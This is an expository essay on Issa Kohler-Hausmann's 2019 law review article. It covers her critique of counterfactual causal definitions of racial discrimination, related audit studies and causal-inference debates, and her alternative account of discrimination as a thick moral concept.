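# Issa Kohler-Hausmann's "Eddie Murphy" paper (2019): the argument against treating race as a separable cause

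## Before 2019: race as a treatment in experiments and statistics

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Northwestern University Law Review, 2019), the Yale legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that courts and social scientists use a wrong definition of racial discrimination. Under that definition, which she calls the counterfactual causal model, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had only the person's race been different. She objects that race is a social status that centuries of law and custom have worked into nearly every part of a person's life, so it is impossible to change a person's race and nothing else.

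The definition rests on a theory of causation that statisticians built around experiments on such things as fertilizer. Two of the theory's main developers denied that race could be a cause in the theory's sense, though one of them, Donald Rubin, later helped find a way around that objection.

### The sketch

The article takes its name from "White Like Me," a short film that the American comedy show Saturday Night Live broadcast in 1984. In it, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy goes undercover as a white man in New York. He prepares by watching the soap opera *Dynasty* and reading Hallmark greeting cards, then puts on white makeup and goes out as "Mr. White." A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. On a city bus, the riders start a party with music and drinks once the last Black passenger gets off. A bank lends him 50,000 dollars even though he has no collateral, credit or identification,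 and the banker assures him he need not really pay it back. The film parodies *Black Like Me* (1961), in which the white journalist John Howard Griffin described traveling through the Deep South of the 1950s after taking medication to darken his skin.

Kohler-Hausmann writes that Murphy "pioneered the field of audit studies," and admits in a footnote that she is joking. An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send decision-makers matched testers, or matched applications, that differ in a sign of race. Studies that use applications are called correspondence studies. Researchers were running such experiments long before 1984, and she cites one from 1962. But the joke has a point, because Murphy is the same man with and without the makeup, while the two testers in a real audit are different people, however carefully researchers match them. Kohler-Hausmann completes the experiment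 by imagining a second visit to the shop, in which Murphy walks in as himself, with the same clothes and manner, and has to pay for his newspaper. Only his race seems to have changed between the visits, so it seems that his race made the difference.

### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

The statistician Paul Holland set out the formal version of this reasoning in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). He credited the model to Rubin, though he traced its central idea to a 1935 paper by Jerzy Neyman on agricultural trials. The farming background matters because a plot of land stays the same plot whether or not anyone fertilizes it.

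The model starts with a population of units, the things to which someone might do something: people, households, plots. A treatment is a change that could be applied to a unit while it stays otherwise the same unit. In the simplest case there are two conditions, the treatment $t$ and a control $c$, which may just be the absence of $t$. It must be possible for every unit to receive either one. Each unit $u$ then has two potential outcomes. $Y_t(u)$ is the result that would follow if $u$ received the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ the result that would follow if the same unit, at the same time, received the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

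$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Nobody can observe this number, because a unit either gets the treatment or does not, and the other outcome stays hypothetical. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Sometimes an assumption gets around it. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable if the lamp has not been flickering. Such assumptions are less reliable for people, so statisticians usually settle for the average effect over a population. This equals the average of $Y_t$ minus the average of $Y_c$, and the two averages can come from different units.

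An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Four job seekers each send out twenty applications. The treatment is a course of interview coaching, and the outcome is the number of job offers. An all-knowing observer could fill in the whole table:

| Job seeker | Offers without coaching ($Y_c$) | Offers with coaching ($Y_t$) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 |
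| Carla | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Coaching adds one offer on average, but an ordinary researcher sees only one outcome per row. Suppose Ana and Ben, who are struggling, sign up for the course and the other two do not. The coached pair average 3 offers and the uncoached pair 4.5, so the course looks harmful. If the researcher had chosen the pair at random, a single draw could still have misled her, since the difference ranges from -1.5 to 3.5 depending on who is picked. But over all six possible draws the difference averages exactly 1, the true figure, and with thousands of job seekers a single draw would come close to it. Random assignment works because it breaks the link between who gets the treatment and how well they would have done anyway. Without it, researchers try to compare treated and untreated units that were alike beforehand in every relevant respect,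 and hope they have measured everything that matters.

### Whether race can be a treatment

If the treatment is race instead, and Ana is Black, the empty cell in the table is the number of offers she would have received had she been white. It is unclear whom that cell describes. It could be a woman who became white this morning, or one who grew up in a white family and went to different schools, perhaps in another town.

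Rubin and Holland both thought such a cell has no definite content. In *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (1978), Rubin defined causal effects as comparisons among the values that would appear under different treatment assignments, and required each treatment to consist of actions that someone could apply to every unit. Everyday talk of causes often fails this test, and he held that the causal question then has no answer within the model. Holland compared three explanations of a student's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, she is a woman. Coaching fits the model easily. Studying is a doubtful case, since it is hard to say what exposing someone to a voluntary activity would mean. Being a woman does not fit at all, because it is an attribute of the unit, and for an attribute to change, the unit must change "in some way and no longer be the same unit." On Holland's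 account, the third explanation can mean only that women did better on the exam than men. He said the same of a student's race and summed up the rule in a motto he and Rubin had coined together, "no causation without manipulation."

Holland meant his motto to allow any treatment that is possible in principle, including those that cost or ethics would always rule out in practice. The economist James Heckman objected in 2005 that Holland had mixed up two problems, defining an effect and measuring it. Heckman argued that a theorist can define an effect by describing a hypothetical situation, even if no data would ever allow anyone to measure it. That is a fair point about definitions in general, but it helps with race only if somebody can describe the hypothetical situation, and Holland's complaint was that nobody can do this for attributes.

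A second difficulty is that the model separates facts about a unit that were settled before the treatment from those the treatment may have affected. If a person's race is assigned at birth, practically everything else about the person comes afterward. In Kohler-Hausmann's example, Murphy's education, class, speech and humor all took shape while he was living as a Black man in the United States. This undermines the usual statistical remedy of comparing people who are alike in other respects. A researcher might compare the wages of Black and white workers with the same schooling. If race affected the schooling, she has removed part of the effect she wanted to measure. She may also have distorted the rest, since a Black worker who overcame great obstacles to reach a good college may well be more driven than white classmates who faced fewer.

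Despite all this, social scientists went on defining discrimination as an effect of race. The standard statement is in *Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions. It says that to measure discrimination, researchers must answer a counterfactual question, namely how a nonwhite person would have fared as a white one. The report illustrates this with *The Sneetches*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss about creatures who enjoy privileges only if they have stars on their bellies. A machine can add or remove a star, so an observer can see how the same Sneetch fares with and without one. Nobody can change a human being's race this way, and the report concludes that researchers must fall back on second-best methods of estimating the same quantity. Holland had considered this impossibility a gap in the definition,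 but the report treats it as a practical obstacle. Sneetches are also an odd model for race, since the star is the only difference between the two kinds.

### Greiner and Rubin's answer: perceived race

Rubin himself and the legal scholar James Greiner tried to preserve the causal question by changing what it asked about. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effects of other people's perception of a person's race instead of the person's actual race. The unit is then the decision-maker, such as an employer or prosecutor, rather than the job applicant or defendant. The treatment is the decision-maker's perception of the applicant or defendant as Black or white. An employer can in principle receive either treatment, because a researcher can change the name on an application while the employer stays the same.

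The timing problem also eases, because treatment now takes place when the decision-maker first perceives the candidate's race. Anything settled before then, such as the candidate's schooling, is background that a researcher may hold fixed. What the decision-maker learns or concludes later may already be affected by the perception, so the researcher must not hold it fixed. An officer's note that a driver seemed nervous is an obvious example, if the officer wrote it after seeing the driver's face. Greiner and Rubin worked through these matters using studies of race in death penalty decisions, where it matters a great deal which stage of a case the researcher starts from.

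Greiner acknowledged a moral drawback of the method in *Timing Is Everything*, a February 2007 blog post. He wrote that it works well only if we are willing to "exonerate the decision maker" for everything that happened before the first perception. He found this acceptable in employment law, which does not usually hold an employer responsible for what an applicant's schools did to her. His counterexample was college sports, where a university might defend spending less on women's teams by showing that its female students care less about sports. Greiner thought that earlier stereotyping had probably shaped those preferences and that we might want the university to counteract it. In that case a researcher cannot hold the preferences fixed, and the method loses much of its advantage. In a companion post, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, he listed questions the method cannot answer because they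 involve no specific actor whose perceptions a researcher could vary. Among them are the effect of gender on salaries nationwide and the effect of a candidate's race on election results.

The new quantity therefore differs from the one in the National Research Council's definition. Suppose an employer hires strictly by the reputation of an applicant's high school, in a city where the reputable schools are nearly all white. Changing the race he perceives on an application would not change his decision, so the effect of perceived race is zero. Yet many of the Black applicants he turned down would have got the job had they been born white, because they would have gone to other schools. Greiner and Rubin's method addresses a narrower question than the council's, but one that can be answered.

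It has one provided that several assumptions hold, which Kohler-Hausmann sets out in some detail:

- The perception must be a definite thing with a definite alternative. Seeing a candidate as Black has to be one state of mind, and the same one for every decision-maker in the study. Greiner and Rubin allow some loosening here, for instance to degrees of perceived race.
- How the perception came about must make no difference. A name on a page, a voice on the telephone and an hour's conversation have to produce the same response if they produce the same belief about race.
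- One decision-maker's response must not depend on the race that other decision-makers perceived.

Studies that rely on existing records instead of an experiment also depend on the assumption that, among candidates with the same recorded background, perceived race is unrelated to how the decision-maker would have responded in either condition. Kohler-Hausmann rejects the approach because it presupposes that the decision-maker has in mind two candidates who are identical apart from race. On its own terms, though, the approach answers both of the statisticians' objections, and it describes fairly well what experimenters had been doing for decades.

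### Two field experiments

Researchers who run audits with live testers spend most of their effort making the testers alike. For a 1995 study of bargaining over new cars, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman chose testers who were 28 to 32 years old, with similar education and average looks. They dressed the testers in similar "yuppie" clothes, had them drive similar rented cars to the dealers, and gave them a script that covered gestures as well as words.

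The sociologist Devah Pager used the method in Milwaukee to study the effects of race and of a criminal record together. Her testers were two pairs of college students, one pair white and one Black. She matched the students within each pair on age, appearance and general manner, and gave them fictitious résumés with equivalent schooling and work experience. The two students in each pair took turns presenting themselves as having a felony drug conviction. The testers applied for entry-level jobs at 350 employers. Pager reported in 2003 that white testers got callbacks from 34 percent of employers when they presented no record and 17 percent when they presented one. For Black testers the figures were 14 percent and 5 percent. White testers with a record thus did slightly better than Black testers without one. Pager later repeated the study in New York City with broadly similar results.

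In the Milwaukee study, the comparison by criminal record is more tightly controlled than the comparison by race. Both members of a pair applied to the same employer, so the study measures the effect of a record within one workplace. The white pair and the Black pair visited different employers, so the racial gap is a difference between two averages. That comparison is valid in the model if chance decided which pair visited which employer, but the white and Black testers are still different people who may differ in ways other than race. Heckman has long raised a related objection to audits in general, that employers may notice things about the testers that the researchers did not. He argues that even if the two groups are equal on average in these respects, one may vary more than the other, which can create or hide a gap in callbacks.

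Sending résumés instead of people avoids the problem of live testers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, or about one for every ten advertisements answered. Those with Black-sounding names drew callbacks 6.45 percent of the time, or about one for every fifteen.

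This résumé experiment comes close to the one that Greiner and Rubin's framework calls for. Each employer is a unit, the name delivers the treatment, and randomization balances other differences on average. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), a Phenomenal World essay on causal approaches to discrimination, explains that on the usual reading, the résumés were identical except for the names, so the gap must be due to employers' perception of race. That reading makes it natural to call the gap the "direct effect of race."

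Two details complicate that reading. First, the experimenters controlled the name but couldn't observe what employers inferred from it. This led the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow to suggest in 2016 that the treatment in such studies is a signal of race, not a perception of it. Some employers may have missed the signal, and others may also have read the name as a hint of social class. Second, Bertrand and Mullainathan had made some résumés stronger than others, with more experience and fewer gaps, and the stronger résumés brought a clear gain in callbacks for white-sounding names but a much smaller one for Black-sounding names.

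## The 2019 argument: why race cannot be changed on its own

Under the counterfactual causal model, Murphy changes his race when he changes the color of his face with makeup. Kohler-Hausmann denies this. Her objection is not that nobody can change a person's race, and she thinks the long debate over that difficulty has missed the point. Like Heckman, she separates defining an effect from measuring it. If race could vary by itself, the practical obstacles would hardly matter, because researchers could use makeup, as Murphy does, or names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did.

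### Constructivism about race

She bases the denial on constructivism about race, the view that social history and practice, not biology, produce racial categories. Constructivists reject an older idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Race*, that humanity divides into a few groups, each with an inherited biological foundation that all its members share and nobody else does.

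In Kohler-Hausmann's account, the American racial categories took shape over centuries, starting with colonization and chattel slavery. Immigration law, Jim Crow, segregated housing and schools, and the violent policing of intimate relationships then kept them in force. These practices turned certain physical features into marks of status. She calls such marks signifiers, and they include skin color, names, and ways of speaking. People use signifiers to tell what race someone is, but on her view the race itself is the social position and the meanings that go with it. In roughly the same way, a wedding ring signals that someone is married, but putting one on does not marry anybody. Race is still real even though its origin is social, and she notes that a wink or a hoodie can get someone killed.

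Most social scientists say they accept constructivism. Kohler-Hausmann objects that they forget it when they choose their methods, and talk about race as if it were a trait like height.

### The argument in five steps

Her argument runs as follows:

1. In the counterfactual causal model, a treatment must leave the unit otherwise the same.
2. Race is a status that consists of social relations and meanings, and its signifiers alter what a person's other traits mean.
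3. A supposed change of race therefore either changes much more than race, or changes only a signifier, which is not race.
4. So there is no effect of "race alone" to measure.
5. So discrimination cannot be defined as that effect.

Step 1 comes from the statisticians. The move from step 4 to step 5 assumes that discrimination exists. Without that assumption, one could keep the definition and conclude that nobody discriminates. Few people would dispute the assumption, so the argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. Kohler-Hausmann supports them with two kinds of example, about the lives people have led and about how people perceive one another.

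### Changes that reach into the past

The examples about people's lives depend on the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between two ways of imagining a different present. We can keep the past as it was and suppose that the usual causes somehow failed to have their usual effects. Or we can reason backward to what must have been different earlier, which Lewis called backtracking. Kohler-Hausmann points out that a treatment has to be nonbacktracking, meaning that it changes something about the unit now without changing its history. Fertilizing a field easily meets this condition.

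Her example of a change that does not meet it is the inauguration of Hillary Clinton instead of Donald Trump on January 20, 2017. That change could not have happened on its own. Clinton would first have had to win the election, and for that, other things would have had to go differently, such as voter turnout or the timing of an FBI announcement about emails found on Anthony Weiner's laptop. Asking how Clinton's inauguration would have affected ridership on the Washington Metro that day therefore means comparing the events that led to each inauguration as well as the inaugurations themselves.

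Kohler-Hausmann argues that a white Eddie Murphy at twenty-three would also need a different past. Race affects even the medical care people get before they are born and when they are dying.

The Metro question is easier to repair than she suggests. A researcher could move the change back to election day, leave everything before the vote alone, and ask what would have happened if Clinton had narrowly won. Doing the same with race would mean moving the change back to birth or earlier. The result might be called the effect of being born into one race and not another, but it would be the effect of a whole life. A shopkeeper deciding whether to charge for a newspaper is responding to something much narrower.

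The paper also draws an analogy with a political scientist who wants to know how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects some national outcome. She could compare the two countries' resources, institutions and histories. But if she held all of these fixed to isolate the effect of being Germany, she would remove everything that makes the country Germany.

### The high-school diploma

Even applicants who exist only on paper, with no childhoods to change, may be hard to make identical except for race. Kohler-Hausmann asks how a researcher would give a Black and a white applicant the same education. Writing "high school diploma" on both résumés may not be enough, because segregation and the neglect of Black schools have left large differences in average school quality in most major American cities. An employer who knows or assumes this may value the two diplomas differently.

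The researcher could instead have the Black applicant graduate from a well-known, mostly white school. The employer might then suspect that the school had made allowances for him, which is the kind of suspicion Justice Clarence Thomas worries affirmative action will encourage. Sending both applicants to an integrated school would make them both unusual if the city has only a handful of such schools, and the school may still segregate its students inside the building. Adding an aptitude score does not solve the problem either, because such tests measure abilities that people develop in particular surroundings, and those surroundings differ by race.

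As an invented example, suppose an employer believes that graduates of the city's mostly white schools average 80 on a skills test and graduates of its mostly Black schools average 60. When both résumés say only "high school diploma," he takes the same words to mean a score of about 80 for the white applicant and 60 for the Black applicant. If a researcher then adds a score of 80 to each résumé, the employer no longer has to guess, but the applicants now differ in another way. The Black applicant's score is 20 points higher than he expected, while the white applicant's is what he expected. He may admire the Black applicant's determination, or he may distrust the score.

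Kohler-Hausmann follows this process to its limit. A perfect experiment would cancel every average difference that racial history has produced between the applicants, and would also convince the employer that the usual stereotypes did not apply to them. He could then react only to skin color without its social meaning. If he still preferred the white applicant, the experiment would have detected a dislike of certain bodies, and she doubts that constitutional amendments and federal agencies exist to deal with that. She allows that a researcher can defend choosing one of the imperfect designs, but the researcher will have to appeal to facts about society and to a view of what is fair, because no résumé is racially neutral.

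### Race in the decision-maker's mind

Greiner and Rubin's perceived-race approach changes only what an employer believes about a candidate, so it seems to avoid at least the problem with Murphy's childhood. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the employer would now have to make the impossible comparison himself. He would have to perceive a neutral candidate with certain credentials, to whom race was then added. She thinks people in a racially divided society do not see one another that way, and could do so only if race were like freckles, which anyone can identify by looking for small dots on a face, without knowing anything about the society.

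This reply overstates what the approach requires, which is only that the employer stay the same. If the name lowers the employer's opinion of the diploma, that is part of the effect. A researcher who randomly gave some job applicants wedding rings would learn how employers respond to apparent marriage, including whatever they assume about children or reliability. The experiment would measure a real effect, but the researcher could not describe it as the effect of marriage apart from those assumptions.

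Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop the point in a way that largely avoids this objection. They accept for the sake of argument that discrimination is an effect of perceived race, and ask what people perceive when they perceive race. On a thin view, people perceive something like skin color or ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend a thick view, on which what people perceive is a stock of associations and beliefs through which they interpret everything else about someone.

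Their main illustration is a society that believes in witches. Officially, a witch is someone who weighs less than a duck, a test borrowed from a Monty Python film. But people recognize witches by their warts and pointed hats, and expect them to have occult powers. A visiting anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. Some viewers see her with the hat and warts, others without, and the anthropologist records who screams. If viewers learned only the woman's weight from the hat and warts, both groups would see the same behavior by women of different weights. Instead, one group sees a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the other sees a woman talking to herself and waving a branch.

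Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say race works similarly. They cite work by psychologists Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard on how people more readily see a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. Other cues can also affect how people perceive race. Jonathan Freeman and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more likely to classify someone as white if he wore high-status clothes.

They then apply this to studies of prosecutors, which usually aim at the following quantity:

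$$E[Y_i(D=b,\ X=x) - Y_i(D=w,\ X=x)]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the charging decision in case $i$, $D$ is the race the prosecutor perceives (Black or white), and $X$ is everything else in the file. $E$ stands for the average over all cases. Writing $D$ and $X$ separately suggests that the prosecutor takes in two independent facts, for instance that the arrestee is Black and that he has no prior arrests. But if the prosecutor believes that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest, a clean record will mean something different to her in a Black arrestee's file than in a white arrestee's. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore rewrite the quantity:

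$$E[Y_i(D=b\ \ DX=bx) - Y_i(D=w\ \ DX=wx)]$$

The symbol $DX$ stands for the record understood as the record of a person of that race, not for $D$ multiplied by $X$. The comparison is to reading the word "effect," which we don't do by reading "e" and "ffect" and letting the two interact.

As with the aptitude score, giving a Black arrestee and a white arrestee the same details makes them alike in one respect but different in another. Suppose the police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find nothing odd about the Black man being there but wonder what the white man was doing there. No choice of details makes the two cases the same in every way that could matter to her, so a researcher has to decide which similarities should require equal treatment.

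That decision can change whether a disparity counts as discrimination. Johann Gaebler and colleagues reported in 2022 that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges, prior arrests and other recorded details matched. They concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this finding rules out discrimination only if prosecutors should treat equal records equally. Someone might think a prior arrest is weaker evidence about a person whom the police have stopped more often because of his race. They also cite a 2022 article by Kohler-Hausmann on misdemeanor cases in which white arrestees faced charges more often than Black arrestees with similar records. The usual definition would count this as discrimination against white people, but on their view the answer depends on how prosecutors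 ought to interpret the records.

This supports a weaker conclusion than step 4 of the 2019 argument. The rewritten formula is still a difference between two outcomes for the same prosecutor, so there is an effect to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible or misguided, but they deny that a researcher can determine from statistics alone which parts of the effect belong to race and which parts count as discrimination.

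### A bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, start from constructivism as Kohler-Hausmann does, but use it to defend causal research. They argue that if race is a composite of many social and physical elements, researchers can study those elements one at a time. Nobody can change a person's race as a whole, but names, dialects and neighborhoods can all change. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, as résumé experiments do. The other compares members of a single racial group who differ in some changeable element, such as neighborhood.

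The political scientist Tom Pepinsky liked the idea but raised a doubt about it on his blog while the proposal was still unpublished. In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), he suspected that such studies change "the conditions under which race is understood, encountered, produced," rather than race or its sticks.

Kohler-Hausmann's own answer, in a footnote, is that the metaphor implies one can pull out a stick and leave the rest of the bundle as it was. If race has its effects because of how its elements fit together, changing one element may change what the others do. She raises the same objection to a proposal by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who interpret a racial gap in health as the gap that would remain if Black families and neighborhoods had the same distribution of income and status as white ones. She asks why anyone should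 expect being Black to have the same relation to health in a society so different from the present one.

That is a serious problem for VanderWeele and Robinson, who have to imagine a transformed country. It matters much less for an experiment that changes the name on a few thousand résumés. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that a study could in theory send out so many applications from Jamals that employers came to think of the name differently, but ordinary audits are too small for that. Sen and Wasow can therefore keep most of their program, but they give up the claim to have measured the effect of race as a whole, the claim Kohler-Hausmann set out to refute.

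### Strong and weak constructivism

Step 2 says that race consists of social relations and meanings. Many people who call themselves constructivists would not go that far. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" constructivism from "thick" constructivism. On the thin view, social practices explain why people sort one another into races and why the sorting has such large consequences, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. On the thick view, social facts are part of what makes a person Black or white. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes social conditions such as employment and housing along with appearance and ancestry. Charles Mills listed seven criteria that people use to identify their own and others' race, among them culture, experience and self-identification.

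Kohler-Hausmann needs the strong form of constructivism, and she adopts it when she writes that race cannot be a trait or signifier that people simply have. A weak constructivist, though, can accept all the history she offers in support, from slavery through Jim Crow to segregated schools. That history shows that social practice made race important, but it doesn't establish whether a person's schooling and neighborhood are parts of his race or results of it.

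Critics of the strong form worry that it would let people change their race by moving to another neighborhood or enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues respond that a person's race depends on so many things that changing one or two of them will rarely change it. They add that the weak form does not easily account for people who pass as members of another race, or for people whose race changes when they travel to a country that defines racial categories differently.

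If the weak form is right, step 3 fails, because Murphy's looks would be part of his race, not merely a sign of it, and his schooling would be one of its consequences. An experimenter could not change his ancestry, but she could change his appearance, or what an employer believes about his ancestry, and leave the rest of his application alone, so there would be an effect to measure. A weak constructivist can also agree that a Black-sounding name changes how an employer reads a diploma, and would count this as one of the ways race affects hiring. The weak form also does not undermine the 2024 argument about perception, which depends on what people associate with race and not on what makes someone a member of a race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately set aside the question of membership.

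Even on the strong form, step 3 needs rewording. If schooling is part of race, then a change of race that includes different schooling changes nothing besides race. The problem is instead that the model treats race and schooling as separate variables when they overlap. Some later defenders of causal models begin by trying to represent that overlap.

Kohler-Hausmann also answers readers who would rather give up constructivism than accept her conclusion. She imagines a police officer who hates freckles so much that he arrests someone he would otherwise have let go. The arrest is unfair, but nobody would amend the constitution to stop freckle discrimination. Disliking Black skin is different because of what that skin has come to mean, and because so many people and institutions share the dislike. If race were only a bodily trait, she argues, acting on it might be irrational, inefficient or unjust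 in some general way, but it would not be a distinctive wrong.

Her argument works against anyone who thinks of race as a physical feature and says nothing about its history, but other opponents can answer it. In *'Race'*, Mallon (2006) distinguishes skeptics, who think races do not exist, from constructivists and population naturalists. Population naturalists think that some biological groupings of human beings might deserve to be called races, even though no set of traits belongs to all and only the members of each. They can still say that discriminating against members of such a group is especially wrong because of slavery, segregation and what followed. History can help explain why it is wrong to act on race, whatever race is. Weak constructivists can say the same even more easily, so the freckles example gives them no reason to adopt strong constructivism.

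## Her alternative: discrimination as a moral judgment about a social category

Kohler-Hausmann uses one idea from moral philosophy and another from the philosophy of science to explain how racial discrimination differs from an unfair arrest over freckles.

### Thick concepts and fragile glasses

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick ethical concept" for a concept that both describes and evaluates something, such as cowardice or brutality. If someone calls an act cowardly, we learn that they disapprove of it and that somebody gave in to fear. Had they only called it wrong, we would know almost nothing about the act itself. Kohler-Hausmann adds that people need to know a good deal about a society to use such concepts; a visitor who doesn't know how men and women there are supposed to behave, for example, cannot recognize chivalry.

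She thinks discrimination is a concept of this kind. People who call an act discriminatory condemn it for what it does with a social category such as race, so they have to know what that category means in their society. Discrimination does not mean "choosing + bad" or "arresting + mean," since no civil rights statute bans every bad choice or every mean arrest.

Her second idea is constitutive explanation, which explains what something can do by what it is made of and how its parts are organized. Suppose a spoon strikes a wine glass and the glass breaks. We can explain this by the blow, since the glass would otherwise have stayed whole. We can also take the blow as given and explain why a spoon could break the glass, by citing the molecular structure that makes it fragile. A glass with a different structure might have survived, and some later philosophers take this counterfactual as a reason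 to fit constitutive explanations into causal models. Kohler-Hausmann stresses that a thing with a different structure would also be a different kind of thing, as diamond and graphite are different substances though both are made of carbon.

Kohler-Hausmann reads "because of race" as a constitutive explanation. On her reading, a driver who says "I didn't get a ticket because I'm white" means that being white in the United States includes a presumption of innocence and a claim to leniency, and that the officer acted on them. If the driver adds that this was discrimination, he also condemns the officer for doing so.

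Kohler-Hausmann therefore defines an action or practice as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. In a footnote, she gives the example of an employer who dismisses a pregnant woman and insists that the reason was her need for physical accommodations, not her pregnancy. To call this pregnancy discrimination, we have to say that needing accommodations is part of what pregnancy is, and that it is unfair to make her bear the consequences.

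Kohler-Hausmann's definition covers more cases than the counterfactual causal model does. Greiner and Rubin's method would detect no discrimination by the employer who hires strictly by high-school reputation in a segregated city. Under her definition, he may still be discriminating if his rule perpetuates that segregation and we think employers should not do that.

### The island of Royals

She invents an island where everyone is either Royal or non-Royal, to get readers away from categories they take for granted. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks, hold the best jobs and decide what counts as good taste. When a Royal comes along the sidewalk, non-Royals step into the road.

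A visiting anthropologist has to learn what it means to be Royal on the island before she can describe stepping aside on the sidewalk as the debasement of non-Royals, or as proper respect for Royals. If she saw it only as a sensible way of sharing a narrow sidewalk, or as some people's preference for walking in the road, she could not explain why the people who step aside are always the ones without capes, or why they also do worse in the rest of island life. Nor could she understand why the island's politicians are arguing over a bill that would make everybody stay on the sidewalk.

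Kohler-Hausmann says that putting a cape on somebody and watching what happens is an unhelpful way to settle the question, because the cape changes much more than clothing. Other walkers then see the person as a Royal and the stick as a scepter.

That seems too dismissive. If people step aside for anyone in a cape, the anthropologist can rule out the idea that some of them just prefer the road. But she cannot learn from the experiment whether stepping aside is humiliating. An experimenter who moved sirens from car to car would find much the same pattern, since drivers pull over for anything with a siren, but nobody thinks pulling over for an ambulance is degrading.

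### The free newspaper

Kohler-Hausmann treats Murphy's visit to the shop the same way. She accepts that the same man without the makeup had to pay, but she denies that this makes the shopkeeper's act discrimination. A shopkeeper who charged only customers with freckles would produce the same pattern, but we would just think him strange. We recognize discrimination in the sketch because we know what being Black and being white have meant in the United States.

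Gary Becker's economic theory of discrimination seems to cover both shopkeepers. In his theory, people have a "taste for discrimination" if they will give up income to avoid dealing with members of some group. Kohler-Hausmann replies that nobody who grew up in American society can have a mere taste about the signs of race, as one might about freckles. Tastes about race line up across many people and areas of life, as we would expect if they came from a shared history but not if they were random.

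This seems to conflict with her claim that no two candidates differ only in race, because if Murphy was otherwise the same on both visits, she has described a change only in race.

Kohler-Hausmann could reasonably answer that only the makeup changed between the visits, and she never denied that people can change a signifier. When we say that Murphy got the newspaper because he was white, she writes, "white" stands for a collection of social meanings, not for makeup. The makeup invokes those meanings, which affect how the shopkeeper understands the same coat and manner. So there is a true comparison between two visits by one man, but it does not isolate race from everything else. She also reads statements about individuals, such as "If I had been Black, I would have gotten a ticket," as claims about how the police treat Black people and white people in general.

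This answer leaves a difficulty, because the makeup did affect the shopkeeper, and experimenters measure effects of this kind. Kohler-Hausmann can still say that it is not the effect of race alone, and that no such effect is enough to establish discrimination. To support the second point, she cites the lawsuit against Harvard over its admissions policy. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that a certain kind of Asian American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 95 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as African American. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in 2023, but a defender of the policy could accept all the expert's figures and still deny that Harvard had wronged anybody.

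### What audit studies show

Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, says they can provide evidence of discrimination, and dedicates the article in part to the memory of Devah Pager. But she disagrees with the usual explanation of why they are convincing, which is that the researchers have isolated race. She argues that they are convincing because most of us already believe that Black and white applicants with the particular credentials used in the studies should get the same response.

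She brings out this moral assumption by describing an audit in which few people would share it. A man and a woman apply for jobs with the same résumé, wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. If matching the applicants were enough, we would have to call this sex discrimination against him. Many people would hesitate, because a skirt means something different on a man. Others might say it is discrimination, since dress norms help keep the sexes unequal. Both groups would be arguing about what sex means in our society and what employers owe people, and matching the testers more closely would not settle that argument.

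The skirt example is convincing, but the causal finding still matters. Before we can condemn employers for acting on what a name means to them, we need to know that they responded to the name, and the experiment shows that they did.

Kohler-Hausmann also denies that audits are the "gold standard" for every kind of case. She uses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's distinction between methods that clinch a conclusion and methods that vouch for it. A randomized experiment can clinch a narrow claim if its assumptions hold. Other evidence can only vouch for its conclusion, which may be much broader. Lawsuits against the police often require broader claims. The New York Police Department has about 36,000 officers at many levels. The commanders who decide where to send them always know who lives in each neighborhood, so there is no point at which a researcher could change the race they perceive.

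### "Similarly situated" in three courtrooms

The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires treating "similarly situated" people alike. People who challenge an officially neutral policy must usually show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory intent. Kohler-Hausmann points out that this defines discrimination in terms of itself. She argues that many judges supply the missing definition with the counterfactual causal model, asking whether someone of another race in the same situation would have fared better. The outcome then depends on what they count as the same situation.

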